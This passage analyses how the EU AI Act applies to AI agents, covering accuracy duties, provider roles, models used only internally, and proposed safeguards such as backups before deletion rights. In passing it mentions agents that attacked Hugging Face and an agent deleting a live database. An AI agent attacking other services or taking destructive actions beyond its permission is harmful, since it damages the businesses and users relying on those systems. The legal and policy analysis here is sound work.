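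This gap is probably not serious. An agent acts through tool calls, which are outputs of its model, and a tool call that deletes a database influences a virtual environment. The European Commission also considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover agents, though it calls its views preliminary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said agents fall mainly under the rules for general-purpose AI.

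Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems, but they object that the Act's duties suit systems with a fixed task and stable risks, and agents often have neither. For example, the law will require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are. This makes sense for a program that identifies objects in photographs, because a tester can look up the right answers, but less sense for an agent that allocates housing assistance, where several decisions may be reasonable.

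An agent's performance can also change with its surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost, but an improved version did much better. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the same system at its headquarters, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

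The amended Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the original provider to help a customer that turns its product into a high-risk system. But many dangerous changes don't alter a product's purpose. If a shop gives a data-cleaning agent the password to its live database, the agent is still cleaning data, so this rule doesn't require the provider to help.

The provider can also be hard to identify. An OpenClaw owner, for example, may combine the foundation's harness with a vendor's model. The Act assigns duties by role, but these roles are much better suited to a product that one company assembles and sells than to one that its user puts together.

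The EU's AI Act may also not cover models that companies use only internally. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" in the EU. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the duties on model providers may not have applied to it.

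Still, the Commission avoids a practical problem by treating agents as AI systems. Because there are so many definitions of an agent, a separate legal category could lead to disputes over which products belong in it, and companies might redesign products just to stay outside it. Other laws, including data protection law, also apply to agents, but the law firm Hogan Lovells finds that the EU's digital rules as a whole cover them "only in part".

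Lawmakers could close some of the gaps without defining an agent. They could base certain duties on what a system can change, for example by requiring a separate backup before any AI system gets permission to delete live business records. They could also make marketplace operators test how different companies' agents behave together, though agents that meet on the open internet may have no such operator.
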